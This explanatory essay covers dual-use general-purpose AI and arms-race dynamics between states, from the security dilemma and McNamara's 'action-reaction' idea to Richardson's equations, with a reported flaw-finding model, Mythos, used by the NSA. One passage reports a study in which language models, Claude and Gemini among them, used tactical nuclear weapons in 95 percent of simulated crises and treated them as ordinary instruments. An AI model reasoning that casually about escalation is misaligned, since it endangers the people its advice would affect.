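# Dual-use general-purpose AI and action-reaction dynamics in security competition

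## What do "dual-use", "general-purpose" and "action-reaction" mean?

A general-purpose AI model is a program that a developer trains once and others then use for very different tasks, from writing software to designing drugs and sorting images. Users include intelligence agencies and armed forces. A model that helps a company find bugs in its code also helps a state break into a rival's computers. A state that sees a rival gain this ability has reason to acquire it too, or to look for protection against it. Security scholars described this kind of competition long before AI, mostly with nuclear weapons in mind, and much of the vocabulary in the AI debate comes from them.

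Claude Mythos Preview, a model the AI company Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, shows how one ability can serve opposite ends. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for tight security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to get from an ordinary user account to complete control of the machine.

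Maintainers who know about a software flaw can patch it, but an intruder who finds it first can use it to break in. Anthropic reported these flaws to the maintainers, who fixed them, and instead of releasing Mythos to everyone, it gave the model to large software companies and some 40 other organizations for defensive work. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which protects military networks and also spies on foreign ones, received it too. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) broke that news in April, it was unclear how the agency was using the model; others with access were mostly scanning their own systems. In June, a US official said the model had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems during an official test, according to *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026). By August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported,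 tests were under way to see whether Mythos could hack into highly protected foreign networks, while senior NSA officials argued that they needed it to patch the Pentagon's own.

These press accounts rely mostly on unnamed officials, but a public test makes the offensive use plausible. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, found that Mythos could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers told it to and gave it access. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' exercises.

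### Dual-use and general-purpose

A dual-use technology has both civilian uses and military or harmful ones. This definition combines two separate distinctions, civilian versus military and protective versus harmful. A military use can be protective, as when the NSA patches a Pentagon network, and a harmful use can be non-military, as when a criminal gang empties bank accounts. The AI Security Institute was drawing the second distinction when it called AI's hacking abilities dual-use, The Decoder reported, because they pose a security risk and could also greatly strengthen defense. Between rival states, the second distinction is usually the one that matters, because each state already assumes that the other's armed forces will use whatever technology they can get.

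A general-purpose technology is one that improves many activities across an economy and keeps improving itself. A technology can be dual-use without being general-purpose. Enriched uranium is dual-use in the strictest sense, because the same centrifuges can make fuel for a power station, at a few percent of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, or material for a bomb, at around 90 percent. But most industries have no use for it, so a government can license every gram at little cost to the rest of the economy, and inspectors know what sort of plant to look for. Electricity, by contrast, is general-purpose and powers both radar stations and bakeries. A treaty to keep it out of armies would not work, since nobody could restrict its military use without crippling the rest of the economy.

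*The Path of Most Resistance* (Dumbacher, 2025) groups AI with electricity. A bystander cannot see AI in use, and it has a military effect only once someone connects it to hardware or infrastructure, such as a fighter jet or a water plant. States responded to nuclear fission with a non-proliferation treaty that includes safeguards meant to keep civilian programs civilian. Dumbacher finds no international agreement on automation, which armed forces have used since the Second World War.

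Mythos is both dual-use and general-purpose, and being general-purpose makes its dual uses harder to manage. Anthropic attributes the model's hacking skill to its general strength in coding and reasoning, so an organization that wants a better programming assistant tends to get a model that is also better at hacking. Anthropic manages this partly by vetting users. Its filters block risky requests, but since October 2026 qualified security professionals have been able to apply for three tiers of access with fewer blocks. A company can vet its customers this way, but a foreign government has no comparable way to vet the NSA.

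States buy AI models from commercial firms and fund programs of their own. TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* mentions the Pentagon's agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI, and the Inquirer reports that US defense and intelligence agencies have spent billions on their own programs. Rival states can do the same, or they can sign up for a commercial service under cover. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* describes an Iran-linked user of Claude who did this while trying to target US naval forces. Rivals can also download open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may run. Semafor places the best of these less than a year behind the leading models.

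### The threshold of armed conflict

Most of what states do to each other with such tools falls short of war. The threshold of armed conflict is the level of harm above which governments expect a victim to respond with military force. The United Nations Charter recognizes a right of self-defense against an "armed attack" but doesn't say how much harm counts as one, so governments share only a rough idea of where the threshold lies. An attacker has to estimate how much harm the victim will tolerate, and may be wrong.

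Espionage, which takes information but leaves everything working, is the most familiar activity below it. In October 2026 the NSA (2026) and the FBI issued an advisory about hackers linked to the Chinese government who combine automated and hands-on tools to steal sensitive data. In August they had warned of another China-linked group, which targets military networks and critical infrastructure. The advisories offered potential victims technical help to defend themselves, and no one expected a military reply.

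Sabotage damages or slows something. The standard example is Stuxnet, the malicious software that disrupted Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010. Iran did not go to war over it, though an air raid on the same plant would have been far harder to ignore. Dumbacher similarly notes that pipelines and water plants were always open to physical attack, but that such an attack was harder to carry out than a hack and could signal the start of a wider conflict. Hackers have since broken into both kinds of facility in the United States without starting such a conflict. Whether sabotage crosses the threshold for conflict therefore depends on how it is done as well as how much damage it does.

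Influence operations are attempts to change what people believe, for instance with forged recordings or planted stories. Dumbacher sees a high risk that a fake will reach intelligence analysts or a president's staff, and thinks it would be even more dangerous if civilians and leaders stopped trusting reputable sources.

These activities are hard to tell apart. An intruder who can copy files can often delete them, so a government that discovers a foreign intruder in its power grid may not know whether the intruder is spying or preparing an attack.

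### The security dilemma

John Herz, a German-born political scientist, coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950 for a situation in which steps a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe and lead them to respond. The dilemma arises because no higher authority protects states and no state can be sure of another's intentions.

Suppose the armed forces of two states run the same operating system, and neither state plans to attack the other. The first state, afraid of intruders, uses a model to search the software, finds a hundred flaws, patches its own machines and tells nobody. It is now safer, but its neighbor, which has done nothing, is running software with a hundred flaws that a foreign government knows about. The neighbor can find out that the first state has the model, but not how it intends to use the list of flaws. Prudent officials there assume the worst, acquire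 a model themselves, and perhaps break into the first state's networks to learn what it knows. If the first state detects the break-in, it concludes that it was right to be afraid.

The first state could have avoided this at the start by reporting the flaws to the software's maintainers, whose patches would have reached the neighbor too. But it would have had to give up any advantage the flaws gave it over the neighbor, which a frightened government may not want to do.

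In the 1978 article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma's severity depends on two conditions. The offense-defense balance is how cheap and effective attack is relative to defense. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones. Jervis called the world "doubly dangerous" when attack has the advantage and the two can't be told apart, because even a state content with what it has must arm like an aggressor. If defense has the advantage, states can protect themselves without frightening each other much, even when their weapons look alike. If attack has the advantage but offensive weapons are recognizable, a peaceful state can show its intentions by not buying them, and others get some warning about states that do. The world is "doubly safe" when defense has the advantage and defensive weapons are easy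 to recognize.

A model that finds software flaws is hard to classify as offensive or defensive, as the NSA's two uses of Mythos show. Whether such models favor attack or defense overall is still an open question. Anthropic hopes to give defenders "a durable advantage", but that has not yet been demonstrated. Some theorists reject offense-defense theory altogether because states can attack or defend with most weapons. Charles Glaser replies that one should compare how attack and defense fare when both sides have a weapon with how they fare when neither does. That comparison makes sense for software even if an observer can't tell from a single copy of a model whether it is meant for attack or defense.

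The dilemma explains rivalry between states that would rather be left alone, but it does not explain every rivalry. In the 1930s Germany acted out of a desire for its neighbors' territory, not out of fear, and efforts to reassure it helped it. Albert Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist, thought arms-control advocates had forgotten such cases. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), he criticized them for treating American and Soviet weapons programs as a shared failure to notice common interests, when some of the two governments' important interests were opposed.

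It is hard to tell from outside whether a government is arming out of fear or ambition, because in either case it builds weapons and points to its rival as the reason. If the rival holds back, a frightened government can relax, while an ambitious one should take advantage. This test is imperfect, because a frightened government may not notice the restraint or may think it is a trick. Still, much of the argument over the phrase "action-reaction" has been about which of these motives drives governments to arm.

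### Where "action-reaction" comes from

A senior official who had recently left their post told the Inquirer's reporters that giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament". Both the phrase and the idea behind it, that what one side does with a capability determines what the other will do, come from the nuclear debate. The best-known statement of the idea is by Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, who was discussing missile defense.

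The U.S. armed services wanted an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system to shoot down incoming Soviet warheads. McNamara advised against it in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, written in December 1966. He argued that the Soviet Union "would be forced to react" by adding offensive missiles, so the United States would be no less likely to be attacked and would suffer no less damage if it were.

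In his 1967 *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, McNamara estimated that 400 American warheads delivered on the Soviet Union would destroy over a third of its people and half its industry. Suppose that Soviet planners wanted the same number to reach American cities. If an American shield stops half of what they fire, they need 800. Once they have built them, 400 can still get through, as many as without the shield. Planners on both sides are also cautious; McNamara said that security meant assuming "a worst plausible case". If the Soviet planners build 800 warheads because they assume the shield will stop half, and it really stops a quarter, 600 get through and the Americans are worse off than with no shield.

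McNamara tried this argument on the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over lunch at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused", but *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, from American Foreign Relations, says he was furious and thought it irresponsible and immoral to give up defensive weapons and keep offensive ones. Kosygin saw missile defenses as plainly defensive, while McNamara saw them as a threat to the other side's ability to retaliate, which he believed peace depended on. The problem of distinguishability arose here even though no secrecy was involved.

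The phrase "action-reaction" comes from McNamara's speech in San Francisco on September 18, 1967. He said that a nuclear build-up by either side, or even the realistic prospect of one, sets off a reaction on the other, whatever either side intends. "It is precisely this action-reaction phenomenon that fuels an arms race." Yet in the same speech he announced that the United States would build a lighter ABM system against China (U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967). He had also thought differently about build-ups earlier. Michael Krepon's *Action, Reaction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014) quotes a private talk in 1962 in which McNamara advised President Kennedy to take the estimated requirement for nuclear forces, "double it and buy it".

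George Rathjens, an MIT scientist who had served on defense advisory panels, brought the idea to a wider public in 1969 with *The Dynamics of the Arms Race* in Scientific American. He warned that recent American and Soviet decisions might leave both countries less secure. Rathjens emphasized uncertainty and, in a passage Krepon quotes, argued that to break "the action-reaction chains", each side had to know more about what the other had and wanted.

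Wohlstetter argued that the phrase "action-reaction" is either false or empty. If it means that every build-up provokes a bigger one, it is historically false, because a large threat can make a response look futile. McNamara himself made this argument against a heavy ABM system. If "reaction" also covers cutting back or doing nothing, the phrase rules nothing out. Wohlstetter also tested the belief that exaggerated fear drove the competition, which Lewis Richardson's equations of arms spending had made credible between the world wars. Wohlstetter compared 51 American forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber numbers with what the Soviets later deployed, and found that the forecasts were systematically too low. This is strong evidence against habitual overestimation, but it doesn't show whether the two sides were reacting to each other.

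In *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021) found virtually no evidence that the Soviet Union or Russia held back when the United States did. They cite Harold Brown, President Carter's Secretary of Defense, who told Congress in 1979 that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". They argue against the claim that American programs led the race, but they accept that each side took account of the other's forces. Krepon, who thinks the pattern was real, accepts that the two sides were not always in step.

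These objections leave a narrower idea. An action-reaction cycle is a sequence in which one state's capability or deployment causes a rival to change its own, which then affects the first state. The reaction may come late, and it may be a countermeasure instead of a copy. Two states that buy the same technology in the same year, each for its own reasons, are not in a cycle, because neither purchase caused the other. This caution is especially important for a technology that both states would want for their economies anyway.

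## Why is AI used every day while nuclear weapons are held back?

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, when the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Governments that have the weapons guard them and threaten to use them, but hope never to do so. Bernard Brodie, an American strategist, predicted this within a year of Hiroshima. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes his argument that the chief purpose of the armed forces had until then been to win wars, but from then on "must be to avert them".

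Armed forces do not hold AI back as they do nuclear weapons. War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon is adopting AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and that it used AI to support analysis and planning in its recent operations in Iran.

People often compare AI and nuclear weapons. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for governing AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics say the technologies are too different for such lessons. Hatz replies that the differences are part of what makes the comparison useful, because they show where a strategy that worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI.

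### Value that rises by degrees

The ChinaTalk podcast episode *Mythos and National Power*, about Anthropic's model, discussed whether someone had just discovered the "A-bomb of cyber". In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) give a reason to doubt that any current model fits that description. They call the strategic value of acquiring nuclear weapons binary, because a state either has them or doesn't, and even the oldest and crudest bomb changes how others treat its owner. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites at Natanz and Fordow in 2025 out of concern about its nuclear ambitions, although Iran had no bomb yet. Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI's value is continuous because, like a combustion engine's, it depends on how well the technology performs.

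A state can put even the tenth-best AI model to work, whereas it can't use a nuclear bomb that is only nearly finished. For example, an earlier Claude model found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser, 14 of them serious, and Mythos reportedly helped find 271, according to WiredGov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026). The two counts are a poor measure of progress because nobody disclosed how serious the 271 were, but an intruder could do a lot with just 22. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* notes that British and American government testers judged Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models, yet a researcher has already used it to find new flaws.

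This doesn't explain daily use by itself. Aircraft carriers also gain value by degrees, and navies send them to a troubled coast largely so that rivals will see them. The first Soviet bomb test could be detected too. Modern War Institute recounts how British and American weather aircraft, fitted with special paper filters, collected radioactive traces of it, though even then some senior officials in Washington did not want to believe it. An improvement in a rival's AI model leaves no such trace. Other states won't be frightened by an improvement they can't observe, so a state has to run the model to profit from it.

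### Using a capability and possessing it

A government can parade a missile without making it less effective, but if it reveals an exploit, a piece of code that takes advantage of a software flaw, the target would fix the flaw. This is the idea behind one of 48 propositions about cyber conflict that Jason Healey, Divyam Nandrajog and Robert Jervis collected, which says that advantage comes from using capabilities, not from possessing them. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) examined how AI might change each proposition.

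Exploits also expire. A software company may find and fix the flaw an exploit relies on, or remove it by accident in a routine update, so whoever holds the exploit is under pressure to use it while it works. If a flaw has a 5 percent chance of disappearing each month, an exploit for it has a 54 percent chance of still working after a year. If the monthly chance is 20 percent, the exploit has only a 7 percent chance of lasting the year, and saving it for a crisis makes little sense.

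AI is probably raising that monthly chance. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that public disclosures of software flaws in 2026 passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the total for 2025. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* (Chauvin) describes a move from sparse to dense sampling. When few people search a large body of code, two of them seldom find the same flaw, but when models search all of it, they often will. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes the cryptographer Matthew Green's argument that companies could leave government hackers with much less to exploit by continuously searching and patching their own software. Schneier (2026) predicts that the number of flaws found will keep rising and then fall as the models run out of them.

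However, patching takes time because developers have to test a patch for conflicts before they release it. A hurried patch can do harm. Hendrix and Faler took outages at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and the NSA in November 2026 as a sign that the rush to patch was breaking things. Schneier warns that AI is good at working out which flaw a published patch repairs. An attacker can then use the flaw against everyone who has not yet installed the patch. That opportunity lasts for days or weeks, and it also rewards those who act at once.

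Lohn points out that AI could also relieve the pressure to use exploits before they expire. Attackers who can produce new tools whenever they need them have less reason to worry about old ones expiring or to stockpile them. But they also lose less by using an exploit, since they can soon replace one that is exposed. Attackers therefore have less reason to hold exploits back, whether AI makes exploits expire faster or lets attackers replace them faster.

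States never had much reason to hold AI back from espionage, which accounts for much of what they do in each other's networks. A spying tool must be used to collect anything, whereas a deterrent works without being used. Lohn describes large attackers and defenders as constantly launching or repelling attacks, unlike armies, which seldom meet. Cyber persistence theory starts from the same observation and holds that security in networks comes from continuous operations. Lohn also doubts that better AI would reduce the desire to collect information.

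### Who pays for AI, and how armed forces learn to use it

Cyber capabilities cost little to develop compared with planes or tanks, and almost nothing to copy. AI is expensive to develop, but nearly every industry shares the expense, so Lohn expects it to make hacking even cheaper. The exception would be a highly capable hacking system that needed its own huge data sets.

Civilian customers help pay for the development of AI, which they never did for nuclear weapons. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) contrasts the mainly military value of nuclear weapons with the military and economic value of AI. That economic value draws in firms, which built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, while governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero (2024) in *AI and the A-bomb*. Once a firm has trained a model for its paying customers, an intelligence agency can use it to translate another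 document or search another program for only the cost of running it.

In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) set out a theory of how general-purpose technologies affect armed forces. They draw on economic historians, who describe such technologies as widely used, continually improving, and dependent on other inventions and changes around them. For example, factory owners gained little when they merely replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. They gained much more after rearranging their plants so that each machine had its own motor. The full effect on manufacturing did not appear until the 1920s, about fifty years after the first industrial dynamo.

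Ding and Dafoe argue that armed forces go through something similar. Electricity gave them searchlights, field telegraphs, firing circuits for naval guns and motors for submarines, and its effect was the sum of many such improvements. It also made the industries that supplied the armed forces more productive. These changes took decades, and the forces that gained most could draw on a strong civilian electrical industry for people, equipment and know-how. Ding and Dafoe call this link between military gains and civilian industry the industrial dependency hypothesis.

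Ding and Dafoe test this idea on Britain and Russia before and during the First World War. The Russian military made good electric mines and pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and bought critical parts abroad. When it fought Germany at Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies there had 25 telephones, and the Germans had access to detailed Russian marching orders. Russia lost the battle, and 100,000 of its men were taken prisoner. Russia stayed much closer to Britain in submarines, which are not a general-purpose technology, so general backwardness can't explain the whole gap in electrical equipment. This is one case, as they acknowledge, and the AI industry differs from the electrical industry of 1914 in many ways.

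If they are right that the benefits of AI depend on skills and reorganization, we can infer another reason to use it every day, which is that organizations need the practice. An intelligence staff can't reorganize itself around a model it doesn't use. It has to find out which tasks the model does badly, who should check its work, and what to do with the analysts whose old jobs it has taken over. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) points out that AI depends on many opportunities for training, while war is rare and unpredictable. Spying, logistics and network defense offer constant practice, although habits formed in peacetime may not work in the confusion of a battlefield.

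The theory also predicts that the largest military effects of AI will come late, perhaps around the 2050s if AI follows the same timetable as electricity. That looks too slow for hacking, where Lohn expects some of the earliest and largest effects because the work is entirely digital and produces data that developers can use to train the next model.

### No technical line between peaceful and harmful models

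A country can produce nuclear power without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel, the two processes that yield material for a bomb. Klyman and Piliero explain that the United States has based nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries on this distinction. The partners receive fuel for light-water reactors, which are hard to misuse, and agree not to enrich uranium themselves. AI has no comparable division between peaceful and harmful systems. A model that helps scientists synthesize new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

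Klyman and Piliero distinguish civilian from military nuclear technology a little too sharply, since the same centrifuges can produce both fuel and bomb material, and France reprocesses spent fuel for its power stations. Still, an inspector can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, but nobody can take a comparable measurement of an AI model.

The lack of a clear line affects how AI is used as well as how it spreads. A leader who orders a nuclear strike knows, as does everyone else, that it is a different kind of act from anything the country did the day before. An intelligence agency, by contrast, might start by using a model to summarize its own reports, then use it to sort stolen documents, and later to search for new ways into the network they came from. It would need no new technology for any of these steps, and outsiders would notice little change.

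### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how these reasons combine. Suppose a cyber operation brings in information worth 1 unit and costs 0.1 to run, with a 1 in 10,000 chance that the victim responds in a way that costs the attacker 1,000. On average the attacker comes out ahead:

1 − 0.1 − (0.0001 × 1,000) = 0.8

Now suppose a nuclear strike would be worth 1,000, but carries a 90 percent chance of retaliation that costs 1,000,000:

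1,000 − (0.9 × 1,000,000) = −899,000

The deciding difference is how likely the penalty is, not how large. The cyber operation breaks even at a 9 in 10,000 chance of a penalty, and the nuclear strike at 10 in 10,000, so a calculating government would accept almost the same risk of retaliation in both cases. It goes ahead with the operation because it believes the real risk is well below the limit, and it holds back the strike because the real risk is hundreds of times the limit.

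Continuous use depends on officials believing that victims will put up with it. Lohn writes that cyber attacks have a reputation as a "penalty-free form of aggression". If officials underestimate the chance of a penalty by a factor of ten, and it is really 1 in 1,000, the same operation loses 0.1 on average. Lohn thinks AI could raise the risk because attacks would become more frequent, more attackers would carry them out with less oversight, and models may wrongly predict how people in another culture will respond. Even a tiny risk per operation adds up over thousands of them.

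If an attack would cause a country losses of 1,000,000, and a nuclear arsenal lowers the yearly chance of that attack from 2 percent to 1 percent, the arsenal is worth 10,000 a year without being fired. An exploit that the rival doesn't know about has no such deterrent value, because it can't change the rival's plans.

Such calculations leave out the horror that nuclear weapons inspire. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald and others have argued that the taboo on using them is a deep norm and not just a calculation about deterrence. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which cites this work, had language models play simulated nuclear crises. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and Claude and Gemini in particular discussed them as instruments like any other. The models faced no real destruction, so the result is weak evidence about human leaders, but it fits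 the view that such calculations alone would not have kept the weapons unused for eighty years.

### Cyber stockpiles and nuclear threats

Governments do keep some cyber tools in reserve. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) describes the United States as among the earliest and most prolific users of zero-days, flaws still unknown to the software's makers. Some of these flaws were so dangerous that the NSA's hackers wanted to report them to the makers. The government set up the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide which flaws to disclose and which to keep. Healey and Daniel argue that this process must now change because AI is finding so many flaws.

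States also break into networks ahead of time so that they can do damage quickly if they ever need to. An intruder who waits inside a power grid is holding back, as a missile crew does, to avoid retaliation. A blackout might be worth more to the attacker than stolen files, but the victim is much more likely to retaliate for it. Every day, states use these tools in less harmful ways than they could. Lohn suggests that attackers would have less reason to break in ahead of time if they trusted AI to do it quickly and reliably when needed.

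Governments hold back from detonating nuclear weapons but use them every day as threats. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the roles of nuclear weapons in the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review are to deter aggression, reassure allies and achieve American objectives if deterrence fails. A submarine on patrol performs the first two roles without firing anything.

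Lohn himself calls the claim that advantage comes from use rather than possession "somewhat overstated". Governments already consider how many skilled hacking teams a rival has, even when they know nothing about its specific exploits, and they presume that a good enough team can eventually get into any system. AI might make such estimates more accurate. If a rival relies on a commercial model for its attacks, defenders can run the same model against their own networks and see how far it gets. If it gets in every time, the rival may gain some influence from the model before attacking anyone. If the tests are inconclusive, Lohn thinks advantage may still come from use.

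The reception of Mythos supports his doubt. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* says that even without a public release, the model was "already forcing a reckoning" with long-neglected security problems. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) observes that by June the reaction was pushing American AI policy towards more centralized control. So a model can change what others do merely by existing. But a nuclear threat is meant to make others back down, and companies that patch their software and officials who tighten rules are not backing down.

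### If superintelligence brought an all-or-nothing advantage

Horowitz and Kahn concede that achieving superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field, could give its creator a lasting lead and so make AI's value binary. Modern War Institute imagines superintelligence as a "wonder weapon" that overrides cyber defenses and disables an enemy's command systems. According to LawAI, many leaders already expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be militarily decisive. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

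A state may immediately use a system that gives it an all-or-nothing advantage, provided that nobody can hit back. In 1945 only the United States had the atomic bomb, and it dropped two in three days. As the Soviet Union closed the gap, both sides came to rely on a secure second strike, the assured ability to retaliate after an attack.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts this into a formula. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of striking. The prize V at which a state would be indifferent between striking and waiting is

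V = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

With a 10 percent chance of success, damage of 1,000,000 and a negligible cost of striking, the prize would have to be worth 9,000,000 to justify a strike. As the chance of success falls towards zero, the required prize grows without limit. In the paper's model of a race to AGI, by contrast, the winner dominates so completely that the loser can't retaliate, and a state can't make a global catastrophe less likely by waiting. The prospect of disaster therefore gives neither side a reason to wait. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that retaliation is impossible. People who propose deterring AI projects by threatening to sabotage them would dispute that assumption.

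The advantage may also not arrive all at once. Dumbacher expects AGI to add to existing capabilities, following the path of earlier technologies that are not themselves weapons. Modern War Institute notes that states have often taken years or decades to absorb inventions this broad, and that people may be slow to recognize that they have a superintelligence. Horowitz and Kahn stress that less advanced AI has strategic value of its own. A government that hopes to build superintelligence can use every model it gets along the way, whereas the Manhattan Project gave American forces no weapon until the summer of 1945.

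## How does one state's adoption push a rival to respond?

Suppose a navy starts using an AI model to sort its sonar recordings, and so loses track of foreign submarines less often. A neighboring state has to notice this before it can respond. It may read about the contract, hear from a spy, or find that the navy's ships keep turning up near its submarines. Its officials then have to work out what the navy intends. The navy might be using the model to protect merchant ships or to prepare to sink the neighbor's submarines on the first day of a war, and the model would process the same recordings either way.

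If the officials are worried enough, they can respond in four ways. They can copy the navy by buying a sonar model of their own. They can counter the navy's model with quieter submarines or decoys that play recorded engine noise. They can block it by refusing to sell the navy chips or sensors, or sabotage it by breaking into the navy's network and corrupting its recordings.

Any of these responses may leave the navy worse off than before it adopted the model. If the neighbor adopts a similar model, the navy's own submarines become easier to find. If the neighbor's decoys work, the model the navy paid for follows them instead of real submarines. The navy then has to decide whether to respond in turn.

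### Mistakes about what a rival has and wants

Governments respond to what they believe about each other, and those beliefs are often wrong. Around 1960 the United States expected the Soviet Union to deploy intercontinental missiles much faster than it did. Wohlstetter points out that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, did what he could to encourage this mistake. The Americans also underestimated how many shorter-range missiles the Soviets would deploy, which mainly threatened Europe. A government with a new AI system has similar reasons to mislead. It may try to frighten a rival by exaggerating what the system can do, or hide the system's abilities so that the rival doesn't look for a defense.

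Intentions are harder still to judge. Jervis described officials who assume everyone can see that their aims are peaceful, and who conclude that only an aggressor would object to their weapons. In 1949 a senator asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson whether any nation without aggressive plans had cause to fear the NATO treaty. Acheson agreed that none did, and referred any nation that felt targeted to the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no one is chasing them. An admiral who reasoned this way would take the neighbor's decoys as proof that the neighbor had aggressive plans.

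A rival may also misread an attempt to block it. After the Second World War, the United States proposed in the Baruch Plan that an international body control all dangerous nuclear activities. Hatz cites research concluding that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. A government that cuts off a rival's chip supply may describe this as a safety measure and get the same reaction. Sabotage is more openly hostile, though some strategists hope that the threat of it would be enough. Hatz describes a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each power refrains from seeking dominance through superintelligence because the others could attack the infrastructure it depends on.

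### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. They have structured most later thinking about arms races, much as supply and demand curves have structured thinking about markets, Smith (2020) writes in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*. For two states, the equations are

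dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two states' levels of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are how fast those levels change. The reaction coefficients, k and l, measure how strongly each state responds to the other's arms. The restraint coefficients, a and b, measure how much each state holds back because of the expense and fatigue of keeping up its own arms. The constants g and h represent each state's grievances and are negative when that state is content.

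The levels settle if kl is less than ab. Suppose the first state adds one unit of arms. The second eventually adds l/b units in response, and the first answers each of those with k/a units of its own. If the product of these two fractions is less than 1, each round is smaller than the last and the build-up dies out, but if it is more than 1, each round is larger and arms grow without limit. Because only the product matters, a state that reacts weakly can offset a rival that reacts strongly. When a and b are both 1, for example, the levels still settle if one state's reaction coefficient is 1.5 and its rival's is 0.5.

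Now suppose the two states are identical, with a = 1 and g = 1. Their arms levels are always equal, so the equation becomes dx/dt = 1 − (1 − k)x. If k is below 1, arms level off at 1/(1 − k). The table shows what happens when both states start from zero, with time measured in years.

| Reaction coefficient k | Level after 1 year | Level after 10 years | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 1.99 | 2 |
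| 0.9 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 1.05 | 17.2 | none, grows forever |

When k is close to 1, a small difference in k greatly changes where the race ends up, but the effect takes years to show. After one year, a race that will settle at 10 units and one that will never settle are only a tenth of a unit apart, which is too small a gap for any intelligence agency to measure in a rival's AI.

Overestimating a rival's arms has the same effect as reacting to them more strongly. If both states believe that the other has twice the arms it really has, a k of 0.5 works like a k of 1. Each state's arms then grow by one unit every year instead of settling at 2.

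Two contented states can also end up in a race, as the lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* explain. When k = 1.5, a = 1 and g = −1, neither side has a grievance, but each reacts strongly to the other's arms. They disarm if both start with less than 2 units of arms, but arm without limit if both start with more. Richardson thought people often mistake defensiveness for aggressive intent. His equations also show why disarmament alone may not last. If two states with grievances scrap all their weapons, both begin to rearm at once because the grievance terms, g and h, are still positive.

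Smith notes that three countries can form an unstable group even when each pair would be stable. If each country reacts to each of the others with a coefficient of 0.6, and restraint is 1, any two alone would be stable. With all three, each country's combined reaction is 1.2, which exceeds its restraint, so the group is unstable.

Richardson tested his equations on the defense budgets of France and Russia and the opposing alliance of Germany and Austria-Hungary. The four countries' combined spending rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913, with yearly increases of £5.6, £10.1, £23.8 and £50.3 million. Plotted against the level of spending, these increases lie close to a straight line, as the equations predict for an unstable race. Richardson called the fit "marvelously good". But the fit is based on four points, and he recognized that other wars had begun without an arms race.

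### Civilian AI in the equations

To fit the data, Richardson had to let x and y become negative, so he subtracted each side's exports to the other from its defense budget, on the theory that trade creates goodwill and offsets some of the threat. He estimated that goodwill between the alliances would have offset about £195 million of military spending. They were spending slightly more than that in 1909, and he thought this was how the race began.

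Civilian AI may have the opposite effect, since a rival can count a company's models and data centers as military assets in waiting. The following extension is an illustration and not part of Richardson's theory. Let each state have a civilian AI capability of C, and let its rival fear a share s of it as if it were military:

dx/dt = k(y + sC) − ax + g

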